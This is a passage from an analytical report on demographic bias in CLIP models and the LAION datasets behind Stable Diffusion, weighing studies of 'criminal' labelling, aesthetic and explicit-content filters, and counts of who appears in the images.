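Ten of the fourteen models tested are five pairs of near-duplicates, with each pair saved one epoch apart in a single training run on LAION-400M. Only three model designs had versions trained on both datasets. The finding that larger models get worse with more data therefore rests on ViT-L-14 alone. That model also divides images into smaller patches than the others, so its size may not be why it behaved differently.

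The ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B-en also received more training. It processed about 32 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, according to OpenCLIP's file names. The version trained on LAION-400M processed about 13 billion, in 32 passes through its data. A change in the labels could therefore come from the extra training, the new captions, or both.

The method also exaggerates small differences. To turn similarities $c_j$ into percentages, the program computes

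$$p_j=\frac{e^{100c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100c_k}}$$

so a lead of only 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one label 2.7 times as likely as another. The choice of labels matters as well. Hardly anyone captions a portrait "human being", and a plain head-and-shoulders photograph resembles a police mugshot. This could raise the "criminal" score for everyone, though it would not explain the differences between groups, because all the volunteers were photographed in the same way.

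Birhane and colleagues concede that changing the labels, the sentence or the model "allows for trivially flipping the results". They nevertheless attribute the worse results to the larger dataset, because they made standard choices throughout and still got those results. The study's 2023 preprint shows how much the choice of model matters. It reported results only for ViT-L-14 and concluded that the rate at which Black men were labelled criminal had risen fivefold, but with either of the smaller models it would have reported a fall.

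### From CLIP's labels to Stable Diffusion's pictures

Stable Diffusion 1.x uses none of the 14 models; its text encoder comes from OpenAI's own ViT-L/14. Birhane and colleagues tested that model on the same photographs in their 2023 preprint. The model labelled 20% of Black men and 22% of Black women "criminal", and only 13% of all the volunteers "human being". These figures are more relevant to Stable Diffusion 1.x than the 77% for the model trained on LAION-2B-en. Stable Diffusion 2.x uses an encoder from OpenCLIP, but it is the larger ViT-H, which neither study tested.

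Even the figures for OpenAI's model are indirect evidence about Stable Diffusion. The test compares photographs with sentences, so it depends on both CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder and learned to generate images by training on LAION's data.

The test also runs in the opposite direction from image generation. It starts with a photograph of a Black man and checks whether the model picks "criminal" as the closest of eight labels. A user who types "a photo of a criminal" starts with the word, and the result depends on which faces accompanied that word in training. A model could label most men of every race "criminal" and still generate mainly white men for that prompt. But the CLIP model and the generator share training data, so if the CLIP model can learn to associate Black faces with crime from LAION-2B-en, the generator could too.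 Finding out whether it did requires examining the images it generates.

### Dataset size in later research

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) repeated the comparison of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en with different photographs and more labels. They tested ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on about 10,000 face portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes. Besides crime labels, they used negative words for warmth and competence. They measured bias as the relative gap between groups. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of white men criminal, the gap is $(12-8)/8=0.5$.

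In their table, 14 of the 24 measures of bias rose with the larger dataset and ten fell, although they write that every measure got worse. For race and crime on the FairFace portraits, the average gap fell from 1.64 to 1.30 in the smaller model and rose from 2.76 to 4.02 in the larger one. This resembles the split in the 2024 study, although on the everyday scenes the gap rose in both models. Relative gaps are also unstable when a label is rare. The larger model gave only 3% of the FairFace portraits a crime label, whichever dataset it had trained on, and a gap of 4 can mean that 5% of one group and 1% of another received one. The contrast between that 3% and the 77% for Black men in the Chicago photographs suggests that the results depend strongly on the pictures and labels researchers choose.

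Other work supports the idea that some stereotypes appear only with a great deal of data. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements people make about faces. Only models trained on the largest dataset showed human-like impressions of traits that can't be seen, such as trustworthiness. This could help explain the results for ViT-L-14. In preliminary checks, Birhane and colleagues found that the "criminal" label was highly correlated with a face's width relative to its height and with prominent cheekbones.

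Whether more data helps depends partly on what researchers measure. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on datasets of up to 100 billion pairs. Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not weaken the association between gender and occupation, but it narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups. The accuracy comparison kept the number of training examples equal, so it avoids the problem of unequal training in the face test.

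Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, found a similar benefit for accuracy across 194 models. One test asked models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare and models often get them wrong. Accuracy on the worst-served group tended to be higher in models trained on more data (a rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match). There was little sign of this between the two LAION datasets, where accuracy on that group averaged 79% for models trained on LAION-400M and 76% for those trained on LAION-2B, though the LAION-2B models varied widely.

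The source of the data may matter more than the amount. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) found that a CLIP model's training data predicts its biases better than its architecture. In a second test by Sarridis and colleagues, models had to identify types of car against misleading backgrounds. Models trained on about 2 billion carefully filtered pairs averaged 79% on the group they did worst on, compared with 54% for models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered pairs. The researchers attribute the whole gap to filtering, although the two sets of models also differed in design.

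## Filters for caption match, beauty and explicit content

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a filtered subset of the image-caption pairs that LAION's software found on the web. LAION first discarded the pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. For most of version 1.5's training and all of 2.x's, the developers then kept only images with a high predicted score for beauty. For 2.x they also removed images that a classifier rated as explicit.

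All three scores depend on CLIP. The match score compares CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, while the beauty and explicit-content scores come from small models whose only input is the image vector. If CLIP represents photographs of some people badly, that weakness can affect all three filters.

### Caption match

LAION published only the pairs that passed its match filter, so outsiders can't check whom the filter removed. The closest evidence comes from DataComp, a research benchmark whose makers also gathered pairs from Common Crawl but released them before applying CLIP. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong and colleagues ran CLIP on 12.8 million of these pairs and kept the 30% with the highest cosine similarity, as DataComp's makers had done. They then compared each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that were kept.

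The researchers ran Amazon's Rekognition service, which estimates gender and age from appearance, on 100,000 images and analysed the roughly 11,000 that contained exactly one face. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for images labelled male than for those labelled female. The sample had 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards, so the male share rose from about 59% to 62%.

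A different labelling method gave a similar result. Hong and colleagues compared each face's CLIP vector with those of volunteers' portraits in the Chicago Face Database, which was also used in the "criminal" test, and assigned the face the gender of its nearest matches. 28% of male faces passed (847 of 3,070), compared with 25% of female faces (608 of 2,444). Among children and teenagers, girls' images outnumbered boys' and passed more often, but above the age of 20 the pattern reversed.

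Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", because the filter removed more of a group that was already smaller. Their results for race do not fit that description well. Two-thirds of the faces resembled the white volunteers most closely, yet these images passed the filter less often than those matched to Black or Latino volunteers. Only images matched to Asian volunteers passed even less often. The race labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. On studio portraits held back for testing, the method labelled race correctly 91% of the time overall but only 65% for Latina women, and it probably does worse on ordinary web photographs.

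The captions showed larger differences. Pairs with "woman" or "women" in the caption passed 61% of the time, while those with "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often. This may be because CLIP scores how well a caption describes what is visible. A photograph seldom shows that a woman is bisexual, so an accurate caption that mentions her sexuality may score lower than one that leaves it out. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on the filtered pairs would have fewer examples of those four words to learn from.

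The filter also favoured some stereotypical combinations. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed more often when they also had words for women than words for men, while those with "technology" or "career" passed more often with words for men. Captions with "Asian", "Latina" or "Latino" also passed more often when they mentioned a woman.

Part of this may come from the websites rather than from CLIP. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next type of site. They sell pictures through search, so they have good reason to caption them literally. Their pictures are often staged to illustrate an idea such as "career", so a filter that keeps more stock photos will also keep more of the people whom photographers cast in those roles. Hong and colleagues accept that pass rates alone can't separate CLIP's own bias from differences in how sites write captions.

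The researchers found 211 sexually explicit captions on sites that another service had classed as pornographic, violent or extremist, and only 11 of these captions (5%) passed CLIP's match filter. This is evidence against the idea that the filter generally favours pornographic captions, but the sample is small, and DataComp's makers had already removed the captions that their own software recognised as explicit.

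These DataComp rates do not carry over directly to LAION. DataComp's makers removed explicit images and texts before applying the match filter, whereas LAION kept and tagged them. Hong and colleagues also included captions in all languages, and English captions passed far more often than others (48%). That difference matters little for Stable Diffusion 1.x, whose developers used only pairs with English captions. Among English captions, the differences between Western and other countries were smaller.

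LAION's filter was also stricter, keeping about 12% of pairs instead of 30%, and a stricter cut-off can widen a gap between groups. The figures from Rekognition imply that about 25% of images of women and 29% of images of men passed DataComp's cut-off, making images of men 15% more likely to pass. If match scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a difference in averages of 0.12 standard deviations. The same difference would make images of men about 21% more likely to pass a cut-off that keeps 12% of pairs. LAION's actual gap could be larger or smaller, since its pool and its version of CLIP were different.

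### Beauty

From version 1.2 onwards, the developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.x mainly on images with an aesthetic score above 5. CompVis's model card for the early versions also lists a minimum size of 512 by 512 pixels and a low estimated chance of a watermark as conditions for that stage, but no limit on explicit content. For version 2.0, Stability AI lowered the aesthetic cut-off to 4.5.

The scores come from a model that Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built to predict how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a simple linear model on top of CLIP. It multiplies each number in the image's CLIP vector $v$ by a learned weight and adds up the results:

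$$s=w\cdot v+b$$

Because the formula is linear, each feature that CLIP encodes about a picture raises or lowers the score by the same amount, whatever else the picture shows. If CLIP's encoding of "oil painting" or "young woman" aligns with the weights $w$, it raises the score of every such image, including the poor ones.

The weights came from three sets of ratings. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced who had supplied them:

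| Training set | Images | Source of the images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012) | 255,530 | Photographs from an English-language competition site | The site's members | 201 |
| SAC (2022) | 146,372 | AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos (2022) | 26,730 | Web images from LAION-5B | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings. Its documentation says that participants were mostly Western and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". The competition site's members rated each photograph against a contest theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest does not mean the same as a 6 in another. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower ratings, so a model trained on the raw ratings may learn to score unpleasant subjects low.

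Schuhmann also relied on his own taste. He tried more complex models, some of which predicted the ratings more accurately, but chose the linear one because he preferred how it ranked LAION's images. Taylor and colleagues found a video in which he gives the same reason for how he combined the three sets. He presented the model as a first attempt and invited others to improve it, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a successor.

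Of 2.37 billion LAION images with English captions, 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5 for beauty, 600 million at least 5, and 625,000 at least 6.5. The cut-off of 5 for version 1.x therefore removed about three-quarters of these images, and the cut-off of 4.5 for version 2.0 removed about half.

#### Words in the captions of high-scoring images

Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of the 625,000 top-scoring images with those of all 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. For each identity word they computed

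$$\text{PMI}=\log\frac{\text{share of top-scoring captions with the word}}{\text{share of all captions with the word}}$$

which is 0 if the word is equally common in both sets. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of all the identity words, and appeared in 15,706 of the top-scoring captions. Words for men were less common at the top than in the larger set, as were words for Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. "Gay" appeared in 102 of the top captions, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none. "Latino" and its variants had a value of −0.95, which means that they were about 40% to 50% as common at the top as overall, depending on the base of the logarithm. They appeared in only 26 captions.

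Taylor and colleagues connect the result for women with the "male gaze" of Western art, in which women appear as objects for men to look at. The caption counts cannot show this much, because the researchers counted words rather than people, and "man" also occurs in "Spider-Man" and "Isle of Man". "White" had the same value as "Latino", but Hong and colleagues read captions containing "white" and found that most described clothes. Many of the top-scoring images come from photographers' portfolio sites, so the way photographers caption portraits could also explain part of the difference. In a set of paintings that Taylor and colleagues scored separately, nudes got lower marks than portraits (a median of 5.45 against 5.90), which a simple preference for sexualised women would not produce.

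The larger problem with applying this comparison to Stable Diffusion is the threshold. The top-scoring set contains about one in 1,900 of the images that scored at least 4.5. The developers of 1.x and 2.x used cut-offs of 5 and 4.5 respectively, and differences between groups are usually much smaller at such moderate cut-offs than at the very top. The comparison also includes only images that scored at least 4.5, so it doesn't show what the cut-off for 2.0 removed. It is more relevant to people who later adapted image generators using only the top-scoring images, which Taylor and colleagues describe as a common practice.

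#### Scores for museum collections

The researchers also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. These results are more useful here because each department's median score can be compared with the cut-offs of 4.5 and 5.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 |
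| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 |

The cut-off for Stable Diffusion 1.x would keep most of the European paintings and remove most of the African, Oceanian and Islamic works. The lower cut-off for 2.0 would keep more than half of the works in each of these departments except Greek and Roman art.

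Taylor and colleagues say the scores reflect an "imperial gaze", but the table suggests that the type of object matters at least as much as the culture. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as the art of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scored lowest. These departments consist largely of objects photographed for a catalogue, while the high-scoring departments contain flat pictures. Taylor and colleagues also mention this possibility. A fairer test of cultural bias would compare objects of the same type, such as paintings or pots, from different cultures.

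The filter can affect cultures unequally even if the predictor has no preference for European art as such. A filter that favours realistic painting removes more of a culture's best-known art when that art consists of carvings, textiles or ceramics. The museum scores do not show how the filter treats photographs of people from different cultures, and Taylor and colleagues did not test that.

### Explicit content

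A small classifier computes the NSFW score for LAION-5B. It takes an image's CLIP vector and returns a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (explicit). LAION recommended removing images that score 0.5 or more. According to Birhane and colleagues, LAION reported an accuracy of 0.961 on 3,000 hand-labelled images, which is about 117 mistakes.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the filter works. If the 3% of LAION-5B that the classifier flagged is close to the true share of explicit images, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 97% of the time on a random sample. Even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless images, these would make up about a third of everything it flagged. Birhane and colleagues criticise LAION for using accuracy as the only measure and for not analysing what the filter removed.

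#### Thresholds in versions 2.0 and 2.1

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI used a cut-off of 0.1, which its model card calls "conservative". If the scores were accurate probabilities, nine in ten images just above this cut-off would be harmless. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests* reports that Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended the decision by arguing that no critic had given a good reason to release a model trained on both explicit content and pictures of children. He also pointed out that users could add explicit material by training the model further.

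Two weeks later, the company loosened the filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the strict filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said the new setting still removed adult content but produced fewer false alarms.

The new cut-off was 0.98, so the filter removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly explicit. An image with a score of 0.9 would have stayed, although LAION's recommended cut-off of 0.5 would have excluded it. Stability AI's assurance about adult content is therefore hard to accept without a count of the images that scored between 0.5 and 0.98. Later tests found sexualised images of women in the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

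Even so, 2.1 is mostly a product of the strict filter, because its training continued from 2.0. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the training steps for both sizes of the model:

| Model | Steps with cut-off 0.1 | Steps with cut-off 0.98 | Share with the looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-base (512 pixels) | 1,400,000 | 220,000 | 14% |
| 2.1 (768 pixels) | 1,745,000 | 155,000 | 8% |

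These percentages do not measure the looser stage's influence, because it came last and late training can have a large effect on a model's output. They do mean that comparing 2.0 with 2.1 shows the effect of relaxing the filter near the end of training, not of training without it from the start.

#### People removed by a strict cut-off

Stability AI's statement is direct evidence that a strict cut-off removes many people along with the pornography. The company did not publish how many images of people the filter removed, or the gender, age or race of the people in them. Pictures of swimmers, dancers or breastfeeding mothers seem likely to score above 0.1 because they show bare skin. If the classifier scores ordinary pictures of women higher than ordinary pictures of men, the filter would also have reduced women's share of the data. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because pornography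 on the web mostly features women.

The best available estimate for particular groups comes from Díaz and colleagues, who report that such filtering could remove nearly half of the examples of some queer identity terms from LAION-400M. The figure does not apply to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which used a different classifier and dataset, but the same trade-off between removing pornography and keeping examples does.

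Both effects could occur in the same model. A filter might remove most of the pornographic images captioned "Latina" but also many harmless portraits. Researchers could detect the first effect by counting how often the finished model sexualises Latina women. To come closer to detecting the second, they would need to count how often it draws Latina women at all.

#### Hateful captions on images rated safe

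The NSFW classifier does not use the caption. The older tag, which missed most of the suspect "Desi" entries in LAION-400M, has the same weakness. Birhane and colleagues compared the NSFW scores in their LAION-2B-en sample with the scores from their hate-speech detector to find out how much hateful text an image filter removes.

An image's NSFW score was only weakly correlated with its caption's scores for hateful text (0.23), text targeting specific people (0.22) and aggressive text (0.08). Among images with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more, 6.25% had captions that the detector rated as hateful, compared with 0.24% of images below 0.5, which users would keep if they followed LAION's advice.

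If the classifier flags 3% of the images, filtering at 0.5 would leave more than half of the hateful captions in the dataset. Out of every 100,000 captions, about 188 hateful ones would belong to flagged images and about 233 to the rest, because far more images fall below the cut-off than above it. Birhane and colleagues call what remains "trace amounts", which fairly describes the rate but understates how much hateful text is left.

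The detector's mistakes probably account for a larger share of the 0.24% than of the 6.25%, because genuine hate is rarer among captions of ordinary images. But some of the remaining captions were plainly hateful. The auditors read examples and found descriptions of sexual violence against women attached to inoffensive pictures. Such pairs could teach an image generator to connect violent or degrading words with ordinary photographs of women. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering the text and the image separately, and publishing the scores so that users can choose their own cut-offs.

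They did not repeat the comparison at 0.1, the cut-off for version 2.0, or at 0.98, the cut-off for version 2.1. Neither filter checked the text of the captions, but the stricter 2.0 cut-off must have removed at least as many hateful captions as a cut-off of 0.5 would, and the looser 2.1 cut-off cannot have removed more.

### Child sexual abuse material

In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images, and LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In later papers, Taylor and colleagues put the number at over a thousand, while Hong and colleagues write of "thousands". LAION's NSFW classifier had failed to tag some of the images.

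In 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, without the links to suspected child abuse images. Removing even one such link matters to the child in the picture, because everyone who downloads the dataset's images makes another copy. The removals have almost no effect on which groups the dataset shows. If someone removes $k$ pairs from a dataset of $N$, no sizeable group's share can change by more than $k/N$, even if every removed image shows the same group. For 10,000 links out of 5.85 billion, that limit is less than 0.0002 percentage points. If only one pair in a hundred showed a person, a group's share of the people shown would still change by less than 0.02 points.

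Re-LAION-5B has about 350 million fewer pairs than the original, a drop of 6%, and the removal of links to abuse images can account for only a tiny part of the difference. Losing 6% of the pairs could change a group's share by up to six percentage points, but only if nearly all the missing pairs came from one group. Nobody appears to have compared the two releases directly. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled Re-LAION-5B and still found mostly male and mostly white faces.

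The re-release also did not change Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x. Their developers had trained them in 2022 on images from the original list. Copies of those models remained on users' computers after LAION withdrew the list.

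## Counts of the people shown in LAION-400M and LAION-5B

Many captions do not mention the gender or race of the people in the picture, so two teams labelled the pictures themselves. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled nearly 200 million people. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues labelled a sample of faces from Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned release of LAION-5B. Both teams found more men than women, and far more white people than members of any other group. They differ on how large the male majority is, and neither count is precise for the smaller ethnic groups.

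### Labelling 200 million people

In September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues followed LAION's links and recovered 375.7 million pictures, about 91% of the total. They used the object detector YOLO11 to draw a box around each person it found. One annotator checked 200 images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In another 10% the detector had boxed something other than a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. Girrbach and colleagues discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images, so about 29% of the recovered images show a person large enough to label.

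The boxes often cut off a head or contain two people, so the researchers trained their own classifiers to handle such cases. For gender, three AI models that answer questions about images each labelled 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers chose 100,000 boxes, a quarter from each category, and the three models agreed on nearly all of them. They trained a smaller, faster model on four-fifths of these, and it gave the agreed label for 97% of the boxes it had not seen.

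For race, they searched the captions for the names of countries and ethnic groups, and took a million boxes for each of seven categories. They kept a box only if all three models' predictions matched the category that the caption suggested. This left 33.5% of the boxes found with words for Black people, but only 2.7% of those found with words for Latinos. The finished classifier was right on 87% of its test boxes.

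That figure overstates the classifier's performance, because the test boxes went through the same selection. They show people whose appearance matches what three AI models associate with a group. Some of the rejected "Latino" boxes no doubt showed tourists or visiting athletes, but many must have shown Latin Americans whose appearance did not match. The classifier probably labels such people white, Black or "unclear", so it is likely to undercount Latinos.

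### Who appears in LAION-400M

Of the 199.9 million boxes, 42% show men and 35% show women. The other 23% show both or give no clear sign of gender. White people appear in 28% of the boxes, about four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. The classifier could not identify the person's race in more than half of the boxes.

These percentages change considerably when the unclear boxes are excluded. If 51% have no race label, white people make up 28 of the remaining 49 points, or roughly 57% of those with a race label, and Black people make up about 14%. Men make up 55% of the people labelled male or female.

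The people without a label may differ from the rest, so the white share of everyone shown could be anywhere from 28%, if none of them were white, to 79%, if all of them were. In the test set, the classifier marked white people "unclear" more often than other people, which suggests that it undercounts them. Across the whole dataset, however, boxes that scored high for "Black" also tended to score high for "unclear", so it may miss many Black people too.

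Only 17% of the images with people show men and women together. A caption describes the whole picture, so if everyone in the picture is male, a model trained on it can connect every word of the caption with men. Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well such pairings predict the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's images.

China was the country named most often in captions, with 1.78 million images, followed by France, the United States and India. The United States and India had almost the same number of images that also showed a person (603,457 and 601,939), although India has about four times as many inhabitants. Fewer than a quarter of the "China" images contained a person, compared with 36% for the United States. Many of the "China" images without people may show products, or porcelain, which is also called china. A country's name in a caption also does not establish where the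 people come from, since a photograph captioned "our holiday in France" may show tourists from another country.

### How far people agree on race and gender

Two people independently labelled 648 images, and Girrbach and colleagues compared their answers with each other and with the classifier's. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

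Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For race, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and averaged 0.638 between them and the classifier.

The sample contained similar numbers of images from each of the eight categories (seven groups and "unclear"), so chance agreement would be about one in eight. A kappa of 0.654 therefore means that the two people chose the same label for about 70% of the images. The classifier matched a person's label on about 68%, which is close to the best result anyone could expect for perceived race, because the two people disagreed on about 30%.

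Most of the two people's disagreements were over who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over East and Southeast Asian faces. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, found the same difficulty when they asked 19 volunteers to label faces. The volunteers identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. The estimated size of the white majority is therefore more reliable than any figure for Latinos or Middle Eastern people.

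Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree less about darker-skinned people than about lighter-skinned ones. They expected face datasets to apply racial categories inconsistently, even when the categories have the same name, such as "South Asian". Classifiers trained on different datasets may therefore assign the same person to different categories.

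People agree much more about gender than about ethnicity. For *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), three workers labelled the gender and ethnicity of each of 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions, the older web dataset. All three chose the same gender for 92.5% of the people, but the same ethnicity for only 51%. In the LAION-400M check, the classifier and the human labellers never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse. They disagreed about when to answer "unclear", because the classifier sometimes guessed from the clothes of someone who was mostly hidden.

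Labellers can agree and still be wrong, because they may all rely on the same conventions about hair and clothing. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, found that workers disagreed most often about children, people with hidden faces and people whose features did not fit gender stereotypes. Both LAION counts also sort people into only two genders or "unclear", so neither can show how many non-binary people the datasets contain. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that this contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, but argue that photographs seldom reveal a non-binary identity.

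### Crime words in the captions

Girrbach and colleagues used each person's label to check which groups appear alongside words about crime. They searched the captions for 63 words, including "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "fraud", and set aside images with mixed or unclear labels. They then compared each group's share of the remaining matches with its overall share of the dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
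|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

These changes are relative, so an increase of 206% means that the Middle Eastern share roughly triples, but from a small base. If white people make up 57% of those with a race label and Black people 14%, then in the crime images the white share falls to about 45%, which is still the largest of any group, and the Black share rises to about 21%. Men's share of the images that show only one gender rises from slightly more than half to 80% or more.

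A crime word in a caption does not mean the person shown is a criminal. The list includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", so the images could show lawyers, politicians, victims or actors in crime films. A generator can still learn to draw Middle Eastern people when prompted with "terrorist" if the word often captions pictures of Middle Eastern bystanders or soldiers.

The comparison also can't separate prejudiced coverage from differences in the world. Men account for most arrests in most countries, so some of their increase would appear even in a fair sample of news photographs. For Middle Eastern people, much of the increase may come from English-language reporting on wars. The race classifier could also add to this increase. Its "Middle Eastern" training images had captions that named countries such as Iraq and Syria, so it may have learned to treat a uniform or a ruined street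 as a clue to race.

### The tone of the captions

Girrbach and colleagues also scored the captions with VADER, a program that uses a dictionary of positive and negative words to rate a text from −1 to 1. They left out captions that scored exactly zero. Of the rest, 33% were negative for images of men and 21% for images of women. The average score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Captions of Middle Eastern people were the most negative (40%, with an average of 0.03), while those of white and Southeast Asian people had the highest averages, at about 0.11.

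VADER rates a caption's words without regard to the picture. A caption that calls a woman beautiful counts as positive, and a neutral report of a bombing counts as negative. A trained sentiment classifier also labeled more captions positive for women and more negative for men, so the difference does not depend on VADER's dictionary alone.

The results for hateful text were the opposite. The researchers took the hate-speech detector that Birhane's team had run on samples and applied it to captions from the full dataset. Captions of images showing women had higher rates of hateful, targeted and aggressive text than captions of images showing men. This is less surprising given the detector's focus on misogyny, and many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic. Many mildly flattering captions can raise the average sentiment for women even if a small minority of captions are abusive.

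### Topics linked to each group

To identify topics, Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model write a description of each person instead of using the original captions. Other software sorted the descriptions into recurring themes and matched these to a list of 2,392 topics. The researchers then scored how strongly each topic is associated with each combination of gender and race, using PMI, the logarithmic measure that Taylor's team used for words in captions. The table shows a selection from the 20 highest-scoring topics for each group.

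| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault | poverty and hunger, gymnastics, skin conditions |
| East Asian | anime, martial arts, video games | anime, Chinese medicine, school |
| Latino | bullfighting, soccer, Lamborghini | Lamborghini, women's rights, nutrition |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, military service | Islam, religious discrimination, Hanukkah |
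| South Asian | kabaddi (a team sport), cricket, Hinduism | Hinduism, Bollywood, traditional dance |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, labour market, seafood | culture, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing | beauty pageants, contraception, weddings |

Some of these links reflect where people live, such as the link between South Asian men and cricket. The method of labelling race strengthens such links, because the classifier learned from images whose captions named particular countries. The links between Middle Eastern men and firearms and between Black women and poverty are more troubling, because they suggest that the web's pictures of these groups come disproportionately from news reports and charity appeals.

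The topics for white people are ordinary ones, such as weddings, pregnancy and old age. The researchers take this as evidence that white people are the default in the dataset. They may be right, but the group's size also affects the result. A group that already makes up half of the people can at most double its share under any topic, which keeps its scores low and makes its top topics less distinctive. If the scores use natural logarithms, Islam is about 4.8 times as common among Middle Eastern men as expected by chance, while ice hockey is only 1.8 times as common among white men.

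The lists also contain obvious noise. "Curling" and "volcanic eruption" are among the top three topics for Black women. "Java (programming language)" is the top topic for Southeast Asian men, evidently because of the Indonesian island, and "desserts" appears for Middle Eastern men, perhaps through confusion with deserts. "Assault" appears alongside a dozen sports for Black men, so it could partly come from descriptions of tackles. These topics are better treated as leads to check against the images than as measurements.

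### Faces in the larger dataset

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues drew about a million links from Re-LAION-5B, half from its English part and half from its multilingual part, and retrieved 464,161 images. A face detector found 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels, of which 37,331 came from the English part. Two widely used classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, then estimated the gender, race and age of each face.

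The classifiers FairFace and DeepFace both labeled 50% to 60% of people as white, and people aged 20 to 39 were heavily over-represented in both sets of results. The counts for smaller groups differed, with FairFace labeling more people as Middle Eastern and fewer as Asian than DeepFace did.

The two classifiers also gave different results for gender. FairFace labelled 57% to 61% of the faces male, with the higher figure for the multilingual part, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. Wei and colleagues tested both on the same photographs of real people, and FairFace got the gender right 97% of the time, compared with 81% for DeepFace. Doh and Karagianni (2024), in *My Kind of Woman*, tested DeepFace on faces generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found that it mislabelled women far more often than men, and Black women most often.

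Such errors could explain the whole difference. If DeepFace recognises 98% of men but only 64% of women, an average of 81%, then in a dataset that is 59% male it would correctly label 58% of all faces as male and mislabel another 15% as male, for a total of 73%. FairFace's figure is therefore the better estimate. Mislabelling women as men may also explain why DeepFace found too few Black women relative to the dataset's overall make-up, while FairFace found slightly too many.

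FairFace is less accurate for race. On its own benchmark, it correctly classified 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of non-white faces. At those rates, if FairFace labels 55% of a dataset white, the true share would be between 44% (if it mistook every misclassified non-white face for a white one) and 59% (if it never made that mistake). White people would be the largest group in either case.

### Angry men and happy women

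Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a statistic called Ducher's Z to measure which traits go together. They recommended it in an earlier paper, *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), for finding the pairs of group and label that a dataset over- or under-represents.

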